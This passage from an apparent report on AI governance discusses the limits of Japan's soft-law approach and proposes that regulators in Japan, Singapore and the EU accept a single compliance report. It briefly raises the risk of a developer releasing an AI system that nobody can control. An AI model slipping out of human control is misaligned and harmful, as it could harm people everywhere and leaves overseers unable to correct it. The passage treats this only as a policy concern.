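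As with Japan's domestic soft law, the criticism is strongest for extreme risks. A developer that carelessly releases a system nobody can control could harm everyone, including people in countries where every company followed the code.

Linking regulatory systems should also spare companies from proving compliance twice. The 2026 action plan is still at the stage of comparing frameworks to see where they correspond. If regulators in Japan, Singapore and the EU agreed to accept the same report as evidence of compliance, more companies would have a reason to file one, and a false answer could lead to a penalty in at least one of those places.
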